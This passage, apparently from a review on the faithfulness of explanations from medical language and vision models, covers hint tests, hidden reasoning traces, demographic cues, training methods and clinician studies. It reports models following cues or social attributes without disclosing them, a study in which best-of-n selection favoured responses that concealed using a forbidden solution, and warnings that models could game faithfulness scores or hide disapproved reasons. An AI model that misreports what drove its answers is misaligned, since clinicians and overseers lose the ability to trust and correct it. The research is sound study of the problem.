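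The evidence for a trade-off is weak. With only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than one time in five, and the accuracies span less than five percentage points. The three models nearest the line all write long reasoning, which gives them more room to mention a hint. A model can also be near the line without doing well on either measure, since one that scored 50% on both would be exactly on it.

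The combined safety score also hides how its two parts, acknowledgement and resistance, relate. On the 500 questions from MedMCQA, their correlation was −0.72, so models that more often acknowledged hints tended to resist them less. The paper describes this relationship backwards. On the other 1,304 questions, the correlation was −0.03.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before the response that users see, and companies usually withhold the full trace. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either made a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option or asserted without support that this option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they compared whether the trace and the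 response mentioned the added sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: false claim | Chose it: bare assertion | Response omits the false claim | Response omits the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the false clinical claim, and mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of the responses that did not mention the assertion, and these responses made up about 53% of all cases. When it did not mention the false claim, it chose the wrong option only 2% of the time. Whether an omission suggests that the model was misled therefore depends on the type of cue.

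Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A response that repeats the false claim as a medical fact counts as mentioning the claim, even if it does not reveal that the claim came from the added sentence. A response counts as mentioning the assertion only if it refers to the assertion itself.

The two open-weight models, whose reasoning traces the researchers could read, mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of the traces, much more often than in the responses. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap for open-weight models outside medicine, which mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their reasoning and 28.6% of their visible answers. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have mentioned Afolabi and colleagues' hints in reasoning that only their developers could read.

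The effect of a cue depended heavily on its supposed source. The bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, by 53 when it had no particular source, and by 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Source labels also affected how often LLaVA-Med followed the edits in CoT-Mediate.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether a reader could spot steered answers without knowing the cue. They had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered each answer. With the threshold set to flag 5% of answers to questions without a cue, it caught 46% of the steered answers when reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but no more than 18% when reading any model's responses. After the researchers described typical signs of steering to it, these figures rose to 78%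 and 32%. They had found the signs in the same data, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions.

### Cues in questions about X-rays

With vision-language models, researchers can plant a cue in the text or in the image. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) did both with questions about chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They scored the explanations of six models on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer) and confidence calibration.

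Four radiologists rated explanations as a check on the scores. Their agreement with the scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and only 0.091 for confidence. All three values were within the range of agreement between the radiologists themselves. This is weak support for the confidence score, because some of the radiologists hardly agreed with each other on confidence.

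Attribution, the most reliable of the three measures, also separated the models most clearly. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%. Their fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7% respectively. Some open-source models were as accurate as the proprietary ones, so a hospital that compared these models by accuracy alone would miss the difference in attribution.

Moll and colleagues found that cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. They also found that a model could acknowledge a cue without basing its explanation on the image. For example, the explanation "The note suggests pneumonia, and the X-ray confirms it" would acknowledge the cue even if the X-ray showed no sign of pneumonia.

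### Race, sex and social status

Hints are artificial, but medical records routinely contain a patient's race, sex and social circumstances. *Beyond Accuracy* tested six models on 150 MedQA questions, with and without an added opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The openings combined two sexes with three racial or ethnic groups. With an opening added, 20.3% of answers differed from the model's original answer to the same question.

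Some of these changes were probably random. Bolla and colleagues ran the same six models repeatedly, and their results suggest that two runs of MedGemma on an unchanged question would give different answers at most about 8% of the time. The added openings changed 16.0% of MedGemma's answers, so random variation could explain up to half of those changes, and possibly a larger share of the changes in the less stable OpenBioLLM's answers. The openings could also contradict the case, for example by giving an age of 45 in a question about a newborn. The paper does not count how often the explanation for a changed answer mentioned race or sex.

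Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, counted how often models' explanations mentioned a social attribute added to the prompt. They took 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients and asked two models whether the side effect would occur, adding one attribute at a time. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, in the role of a general practitioner, predicted the side effect for 73.7% of patients when the prompt gave their education as less than high school, and for 45.9% of the same patients when it gave a postgraduate degree. Its explanations mentioned education in 5.0% and 3.9% of cases, respectively.

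These figures imply that the two predictions differed for at least 27.8% of patients, and that at most 8.9% had an explanation that mentioned education in either version. For at least 18.9% of patients, then, the prediction changed and neither explanation mentioned education, so removing the explanations that cite social status would not remove its influence.

The prompt told the models to assume that the answer was "Yes" without the attribute and then to take the attribute into account. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much education would matter in ordinary use, but it shows that a model can use an attribute without mentioning it. When the models did mention an attribute, they sometimes gave absurd reasons, such as that high school graduates were more likely to lose their hair from chemotherapy. Like the asthma score in the pneumonia model, such an explanation is useful because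 it gives a doctor a reason to reject the prediction.

Turpin and colleagues found similar omissions outside medicine. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) recounts that the models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotyped feature.

A record can also convey race without stating it, for example by noting that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for the effects of such cues inside three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They identified individual units associated with racial and ethnic groups, then asked the models to infer patients' race from clinical-note sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

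When Hu and colleagues reversed the signals of units associated with the wrong racial group, Llama correctly classified about 80% of the cases it had previously misclassified. The units can thus affect an answer even when the text never names a race. But the task was to guess race, and the researchers did not test whether the same units affect diagnoses. They also point out that whether such units cause harm depends on how the model uses them.

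Some demographic facts should affect the answer. A 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man would not. If her sex changed the model's recommendation, a faithful explanation mentions it, whether or not the influence was medically justified. In Matton and colleagues' anorexia case, Claude's explanations never cited age. Age may have been a good reason for the answer, but a doctor can't judge that unless the explanation mentions it.

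### What counts as a mention

Acknowledgement rates depend on how mentions of the cue are identified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers, in all of which a model had switched to a hinted option. A search for 38 text patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a match raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

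The methods' results differed most for hints that gave a person's opinion. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of these as acknowledged, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search with the panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did. An explanation that begins "The professor suggests B" and then argues for B entirely from the patient's symptoms mentions the opinion without presenting it as a reason.

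The choice of method even changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the search with the panel and seventh by Claude's judgments, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The 51% for Claude in Afolabi and colleagues' study came from a text search, so it is not comparable with rates from studies that used a language model as judge. Researchers can at least check their method against human annotations, as Linzmayer and Elhadad did. Their judge and a human annotator agreed almost perfectly on 100 questions (κ = 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), although the annotator had no clinical training.

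### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short explanation leaves things out, so one that omits the hint may still be right about everything it includes.

One study tested three small language models on general-knowledge questions. At least 80% of their explanations were unfaithful by the hint test. When the study replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint type. The reasoning had therefore contributed to some answers even though it did not mention the hint.

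They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. For each question, they sampled 128 outputs and kept the n that chose the hinted option, of which c mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it is

faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k explanations from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 explanations. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many omissions are mere incompleteness.

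But the value for 16 explanations can be high even when the acknowledgement rate is very low. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A doctor who reads only one explanation would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For hints in metadata or visual markers, generating more explanations hardly helped.

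A medical experiment supports the objection more strongly. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1-14B followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The wrong answer became more likely than not about 35% of the way through the trace when the cue was a false clinical claim, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The written reasoning therefore carried the cue's influence into the answer. The later rise for assertions may only reflect that models tend to settle on an answer near the end, which the researchers could not rule out because they had no comparison with traces from questions without a cue.

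Reasoning that carries a cue's influence can still mislead a reader about where that influence came from. The acknowledgement rate counts only cases in which the model chose a different answer when given the same patient findings without the hint. An explanation that cites only those findings therefore omits the hint that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation need not report every internal computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. Lack of space is a poor justification for omitting the hint from the response when the model's hidden reasoning mentions it, because the model had already put the hint into words.

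## Methods for making explanations more faithful

WeNLEX and concept bottleneck models build a link between explanation and prediction into a new model. Researchers have also tried to get more faithful explanations of existing models by changing the prompt, retraining the model, giving it more information about the image, or having a separate system write the explanation.

### Changing the prompt

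*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested several prompts on 20 MedQA questions. It used Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score, the correlation between a concept's effect on the answer and how often explanations cite it. The table gives this score, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 0.169 (92%) | 0.217 (78%) | 0.286 (44%) |
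| Three solved examples | 0.205 (94%) | 0.146 (74%) | 0.143 (44%) |
| Ten solved examples | 0.206 (92%) | 0.153 (68%) | 0.282 (50%) |
| Answer first, then explain | 0.063 (79%) | 0.145 (70%) | 0.418 (41%) |
| Masked concepts | 0.175 (86%) | 0.120 (61%) | 0.253 (45%) |

McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompt design strongly affects faithfulness, but they have too little data to show it. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 0.3 in each direction, so each model's intervals all overlap. The losses in accuracy are clearer. GPT-4.1-mini lost 13 percentage points when it answered before explaining, and the larger Llama model lost 17 when concepts were masked.

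Masking replaces the key concepts in a question with placeholders such as "[Location]". The model selects the concepts it needs, and only those are revealed. A concept that stays hidden can't affect the answer. Because the model chooses before it sees the hidden values, it has less opportunity to encode the answer in its choice than a selector that has read the whole note. But masking does not show which of the revealed concepts mattered, and the measured faithfulness was no better than with an ordinary prompt.

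Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the score from 0.084 to 0.217 for the larger Llama and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the smaller one, but the intervals around these scores also overlap. McMillan and colleagues suggest that the untuned models may score lower because they react erratically to edits and write confusing explanations, which adds noise. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study that tried examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and changes to internal activations. All three brought only marginal gains, which did not carry over to other benchmarks.

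### Rewarding explanations that match behavior

Training can target faithfulness directly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a random word or a hint into general-knowledge and reasoning questions. They recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer (I = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the explanation mentioned it (M = 1 or 0). The reward was

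r = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

The model therefore earns a reward for mentioning an insertion that mattered and for leaving out one that didn't. Half of the insertions in the training data mattered, so a model that mentioned all of them would earn a reward only half the time.

The correlation between I and M started near zero. After training with hints, it was 0.664 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. With random words, it was 0.536 and 0.404, respectively. The paper reports the same two hint figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. In that method, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became good at this but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations.

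The skill transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. Llama reached only 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and no other transfer worked. The researchers also computed I once, from the original model, although training can change which insertions matter. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards these old labels. They did not measure the effect on accuracy.

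Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps another model to predict behavior. The second model reads a question with a hint, the chain and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the influence of the hint correctly, and then trains on the new version. The score is

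G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly clears.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on general-knowledge questions and tested it on MedQA, where its G-mean rose from 0.247 to 0.718, the largest gain on medical questions among these methods. Training makes a model more open about following hints but does not stop it from following them. In one example, a model that had previously left the user's opinion out of its reasoning wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

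The method was much less effective for hints against an option, such as a comment that marks an answer as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Medical records contain many statements against an option, such as "pulmonary embolism considered unlikely". Hase and Potts also trained models with general changes to the questions, which more closely resemble a change in a patient's findings. This improved the second model's predictions by only about 2 percentage points, and not at all on MMLU. The MedQA result therefore shows that models can learn to report their use of hints, but not that they can report which of a patient's findings they used.

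Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and a small version of the experiment takes about two and a half hours and $6.25 of computing. With gpt-oss-120b, rewriting the chains took two hours to achieve what reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to achieve.

### Visual cues and causal reasoning chains

Researchers working on vision-language models have mostly tried to connect the reasoning more closely to the image. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of all seven models they tested on medical images, by 1.4 to 14.3 percentage points on average. They suspected that the models misread the image at the start and that the error carried through the later steps. To test this, they added a box around the relevant region and a description of the image written by an expert-level model.

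On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, supplying a bounding box and a description for each image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 66.2% to 84.5% with reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% without it. Hulu-Med-7B's accuracy with reasoning rose from 63.2% to 77.9%, still below the 87.4% it scored without reasoning, boxes or descriptions. The method needs no retraining, but it requires a box and a good description for every image, and SLAKE was the only one of the five medical benchmarks that came with boxes.

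These figures measure accuracy, which can improve while explanations remain unfaithful. Wrong boxes and descriptions lowered accuracy, so the additions clearly affect the answers. But a box around the right lower lobe also indicates what a good explanation should mention, whether or not that region determines the model's answer. Testing faithfulness would require a deletion test with random regions as a control.

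*When Models Learn to Ask Why* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, MedCausalX, to reason from the location of an abnormality to its appearance and then to a diagnosis. The training data contained 267,128 samples from 89,342 images. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, the right format and coherent reasoning, with GPT-4o judging whether each step followed from the one before.

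Across four benchmarks, MedCausalX averaged 81.2% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier model. Of the things it mentioned, the share that appeared in neither the image nor the reference answer fell from 47.1% to 36.4%. Training took about 56 hours per dataset on six A100 GPUs.

GPT-4o judges only whether the steps fit together, not whether they produced the diagnosis. Editing the location in the model's reasoning, as in CoT-Mediate, would test this better. Each training example also contains a flawed analysis, a marker that starts a check, and then a corrected analysis. A model could learn to write a mistake and its correction as a routine, even when it had the right answer from the start.

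Some medical research uses "faithfulness" to mean that evidence supports the explanation. *Clinical-R1* (2025) scores how well reasoning cites facts from the case and avoids unsupported statements. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a correct answer only if the cited evidence supports the model's claims. Doctors can check such explanations more easily, but neither method tests whether the explanation describes what produced the answer.

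### Putting a measured attribution into words

Another approach uses separate systems for the prediction and the explanation. A program measures how much each input contributed to the prediction, a language model puts the measurements into words, and a checker compares each claim with the predictor. The text can therefore be checked against something definite, but it can be only as faithful as the measurements, because the language model did not make the prediction.

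Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested this on 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, of whom 91 developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The predictor used demographics, cognitive tests, MRI, PET scans for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the disease), spinal fluid and a genetic test. Kamalov hid every combination of the last four, because many patients never have these tests. Kamalov could then put the real results back and see how the prediction changed.

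The measurements were Shapley values, with one value φₖ for each type of data. They gave credit even to tests that were missing. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as

phantom share = Σ |φₖ| over missing tests / Σ |φₖ| over all data types

The phantom share ranged from 12% to 23% across five ways of handling missing data, and from 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. It was lowest when the predictor received an average value and a flag marking the test as missing. Some of this credit may be legitimate, because a missing test can itself be informative about a patient.

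The phantom share also depends on the baseline. When Kamalov filled in missing tests with average values and measured contributions relative to an average patient, the phantom share was zero, because the filled-in values matched the baseline. With a sample of real patients as the baseline, it was 17.8%.

Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports on 40 of the patients. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote freely, wrote after a prompt that named the missing tests, or filled in a template. In a fourth setup, they also filled in the template, but a checker sent any false claims back to the model for up to three rounds of correction.

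| Writer and method | Missing tests acknowledged | Claims citing a missing test as evidence | Correct about whether a missing test would change the prediction | Correct about the direction of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, free | 47.9% | 2.06% | 38.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen, missing tests named | 88.1% | 0.09% | 26.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen, template | 84.8% | 0.16% | 40.5% | 86.1% |
| Qwen, template and checks | 83.6% | 0.23% | 69.4% | 88.0% |
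| Claude, free | 90.0% | 0.97% | 16.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude, missing tests named | 88.2% | 0.01% | 6.3% | 99.9% |
| Claude, template | 94.5% | 0.14% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Claude, template and checks | 95.2% | 0.00% | 99.9% | 100% |

Naming the missing tests in the prompt made the Qwen models acknowledge most of them and almost stop citing them as evidence. It also led the models to declare a test missing when none was in 3.0% of their reports on complete data, which never happened with the template.

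The checks mainly improved claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a change if restoring the real result moved the predicted probability by at least 0.10. That happened in about 26% of the cases the Qwen models wrote about, so always writing "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 74% of the time. Even with checks, the Qwen models were right only 69.4% of the time. For Claude, the same strategy would have been right about 83% of the time, and only its checked reports did clearly better.

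Even Claude's 99.9% would be hard to reproduce in a clinic. The checker corrected the reports using the hidden test results, and Kamalov scored the reports against the same results. If a patient has never had a PET scan, the checker has no PET result to use. A hospital could instead run the predictor with a range of plausible results and report how often the prediction changes. Kamalov suggests using hypothetical values but did not test them.

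The checker also missed most errors about direction, such as a claim that a finding raised the risk when it lowered it. In a sample of the Qwen reports, a language model judge found 8,615 claims about direction, while the rule-based checker found only 120 about direction or ranking. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 reports contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient, and the checker had flagged none of them. The judge's figures need some caution, because Kamalov validated the judge on only 24 reports, using reference answers that one of the two judge models had drafted and the physician had confirmed.

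The text was more likely to cite a missing test as evidence when the phantom share of attribution was higher. Kamalov reports that the odds doubled with each "unit" of phantom share, but one unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%, so an increase of 10 percentage points would raise the odds by only about 7%.

This approach does not change the predictor, so the predictor's accuracy stays the same. The extra work is in writing and checking the reports. Of the Qwen reports, 73% passed the checks on the first try, while 10% still failed after three rounds.

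### A simpler model that imitates the predictor

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also left the original predictor, a variant of CAML, unchanged. To explain it, they trained a linear model for each medical code to reproduce the predictor's output from the words in the discharge summary. A linear model gives every word a fixed weight, so anyone can see which words raised its score.

The proxy's outputs correlated with the original's at 0.794, and its scores separated the codes that the original assigned from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.980. Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that the proxy is "quite faithful". However, the two models could agree on a code for different reasons. The proxy might give most weight to "metformin" while the original relies on "type 2 diabetes", since the two terms often occur together. Wiegreffe and Pinter's attention imitators had the same problem. Deleting the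 words that the proxy highlights and rerunning the original would directly test whether the original relies on them.

Doctors could also use the proxy alone, and its weights would then be a faithful explanation of its own predictions. However, the proxy is less accurate than the original model. Of the eight codes each model ranked highest for a summary, 70.1% were correct for the original and 48.3% for the proxy.

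### Gaming a faithfulness score

A model's faithfulness score can rise without its explanations becoming more faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how predictions change when a model receives only part of a text. A model can distinguish shortened texts from normal ones and treat them differently. In the earlier example of a discharge note, removing "type 2 diabetes" lowered the predicted probability of diabetes from 0.95 to 0.90, for a comprehensiveness of 0.05. If the model learned to output 0.10 whenever the highlighted words were missing, the same highlight would score 0.85, even though the model's predictions for real patients would not change.

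A simple rule can also score well on hints. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each, and would get 90% right without hints. As in Hase and Potts's experiments, 80% of the hints are wrong. If the model switches to the hinted answer in half of the cases where its own answer would have differed, hints change 37 answers. Its explanations could cite the hint whenever the answer matches it. This rule would correctly identify all 37 changed answers and wrongly include 26 of the other 63, for a G-mean of 0.77. That is higher than the 0.718 on MedQA, although the rule uses no information about what produced the answer.

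This does not mean that the trained models use such a rule. On one task outside medicine, gpt-oss-120b reached a recall of 87% with less than 3% false alarms, which the rule could not achieve. A useful further control would be to train another model to predict the hint's influence from the question, hint and answer alone. If it did as well without the explanation, the explanation would add no evidence about the original model's computation. Hase and Potts included a comparison without the chain of thought but did not train the predicting model for the task.

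Rewards that depend only on the text can encourage a model to hide how it reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a model math problems together with the solution and told it not to use the solution. They then used a reward model, which scores the quality of responses, to pick the best of 16. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted to using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Responses that admitted it scored lower than those that didn't mention it, because the admission showed that the model had broken the instruction. Telling the reward model whether the answer changed when the solution was removed reduced these misleading explanations. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a style reward that ignores medical correctness,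 and warns that longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward in a similar way.

Held-out tests that differ enough from the training can detect some of these problems. Hase and Potts tested hints against an option, and Cheah and colleagues switched between random words and hints. Both tests revealed limits that the main scores did not. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures because none is a gold standard. For example, after training a model on hints, researchers could remove groups of related findings from a case and check whether the explanation cites the groups that affect the prediction.

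Researchers should also measure how often hints change a model's answers before and after training. Hase and Potts found that giving too much weight to the most informative examples could make a model follow hints more often, because in most of those examples it had followed a hint.

Gaming would be hardest to detect if it were selective. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) warns that models could learn to give faithful explanations except when people would disapprove of the real reason. For example, a clinical model might disclose that it followed a professor's hint but never that a patient's education changed its prediction. The held-out cases should therefore include race, education and other influences that a model would be penalized for disclosing.

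## How unfaithful explanations can lead to clinical harm

A woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her X-ray shows an opacity in the right lower lung, which is fluid from heart failure. A model labels the image "pneumonia" and gives the explanation "Opacity in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia." However, the model based its prediction on a metal token in the corner of the image, because X-rays with that token often showed pneumonia in its training data.

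The doctor checks the explanation before acting on it. The image does show an opacity in the location given, which is a sound reason to suspect pneumonia, so she agrees with the model and prescribes antibiotics. The heart failure goes untreated. She missed the fault because it was in the model, which she could not inspect, and she could only check the explanation against the image and her medical knowledge.

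Suppose she had considered pneumonia and heart failure equally likely before she saw the prediction, which means odds of 1 to 1. The prediction should change those odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of pneumonia patients labeled "pneumonia" / share of other patients labeled "pneumonia")

If the model had assessed the lungs and this ratio were 4, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But every X-ray at this hospital carries the token, so the model outputs "pneumonia" just as often for patients who don't have it. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 50%. The explanation leads the doctor to treat a 50% chance of pneumonia as a fairly safe diagnosis. If the explanation had mentioned the token, she might have ordered a blood test for heart failure.

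### Three different failures

In this case, the prediction is wrong and the explanation is unfaithful but medically correct. Any of these three properties can change without the others. The table shows four explanations for a prediction that the model always bases on the token.

| Explanation | Patient | Prediction | Medically correct | Faithful | What a careful doctor notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
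| "Opacity suggests pneumonia" | Opacity from heart failure | wrong | yes | no | nothing |
| "Opacity suggests pneumonia" | Opacity from pneumonia | right | yes | no | nothing |
| "Opacity suggests pneumonia" | Clear lungs | wrong | no | no | there is no opacity |
| "The token suggests pneumonia" | Opacity from heart failure | wrong | no | yes | the model is using the token |

The patient whose opacity does come from pneumonia gets the right treatment, but her case can still lead to harm later, because each correct prediction with a good explanation gives the doctor more reason to trust the next explanation.

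The experiments below measured how clinicians respond to wrong predictions or to medically wrong explanations. None varied faithfulness alone, although some came close.

### When the explanation reveals the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

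The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Model | Explanation | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | +2.9 |
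| Standard | heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased | none | −11.3 |
| Biased | heat map | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, the heat maps improved their accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have lowered accuracy slightly or prevented more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the biased model. Even at the upper limit, clinicians would have been more accurate without the model.

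The highlighted areas in this example came from a model that the researchers had trained to predict age and then presented as a predictor of pneumonia. The maps therefore showed roughly the features that the model used. The experiment compared a fairly faithful but implausible explanation with no explanation. It did not test the effect of an unfaithful explanation, because no group saw the biased predictions with reassuring maps that highlighted the lungs.

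The maps were meant to make the fault obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the model, and that the result surprised them.

One likely reason is that a heat map shows where a model is sensitive but not what it detected there, so the reader has to work that out. Highlighted bone could mean that the model is estimating age, but a doctor might instead think that the map is imprecise and refers to the lung behind the ribs. To benefit from the map, she has to know that it describes the model, recognize that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and discount the prediction. Even if she does all this, the map doesn't suggest another diagnosis.

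*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people sometimes detect fewer errors in a transparent model than in an opaque one, possibly because they have too much information to process.

The type of explanation also affects which faults a reader can find. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type let clinicians verify individual lesions and so find local errors, but not judge how the system combined those lesions into a stage. A similar explanation could help a doctor see that a model has mistaken a rib for a nodule, but not that it gives too much weight to a patient's age.

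Heat maps have shown little benefit with ordinary models too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it included (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

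### When the explanation is convincing

In the heart failure case, the explanation gives the doctor no reason to doubt the prediction. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this situation. The study showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students. It recruited mainly people who had learned to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI system suggested one finding per image, and 70% of its suggestions were correct. Each participant saw 20 images without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a one-sentence explanation and 20 with both.

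The sentences came from a generator trained on MIMIC-NLE, which receives the prediction before it writes. Three radiologists rated the explanations for medical correctness.

Averaged over all images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a sentence were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When a wrong suggestion came with a sentence that was relatively correct medically, participants agreed with the suggestion 10.1 points more often than when they saw no explanation.

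In that last result, as in the heart failure case, the prediction was wrong but the stated findings were sound. It is unknown whether the sentences were also unfaithful. The model might have detected a real opacity and given it too much weight, in which case a sentence about the opacity would be faithful. Kayser and colleagues distinguish medical correctness from faithfulness, and they varied only medical correctness.

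The study also found that a bad explanation can be useful. Participants did best when they saw both a sentence and a heat map, with good explanations for right suggestions and poor ones for wrong suggestions. Their accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without explanations. If a sentence describes an opacity that isn't there, the doctor has reason to doubt the prediction. Training a generator to write more plausible sentences could therefore remove a warning sign unless the sentences also become more faithful.

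Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked the sentences best and the heat maps least. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

In another randomized experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice was wrong in two cases. One group saw boxes around the important regions, and the other saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right in 92.8% of cases, and those who saw typical images were right in 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also tended to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

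Radiologists wrote the advice and drew the boxes in this experiment, so there was no model whose reasons the explanations could describe. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm the explanations caused.

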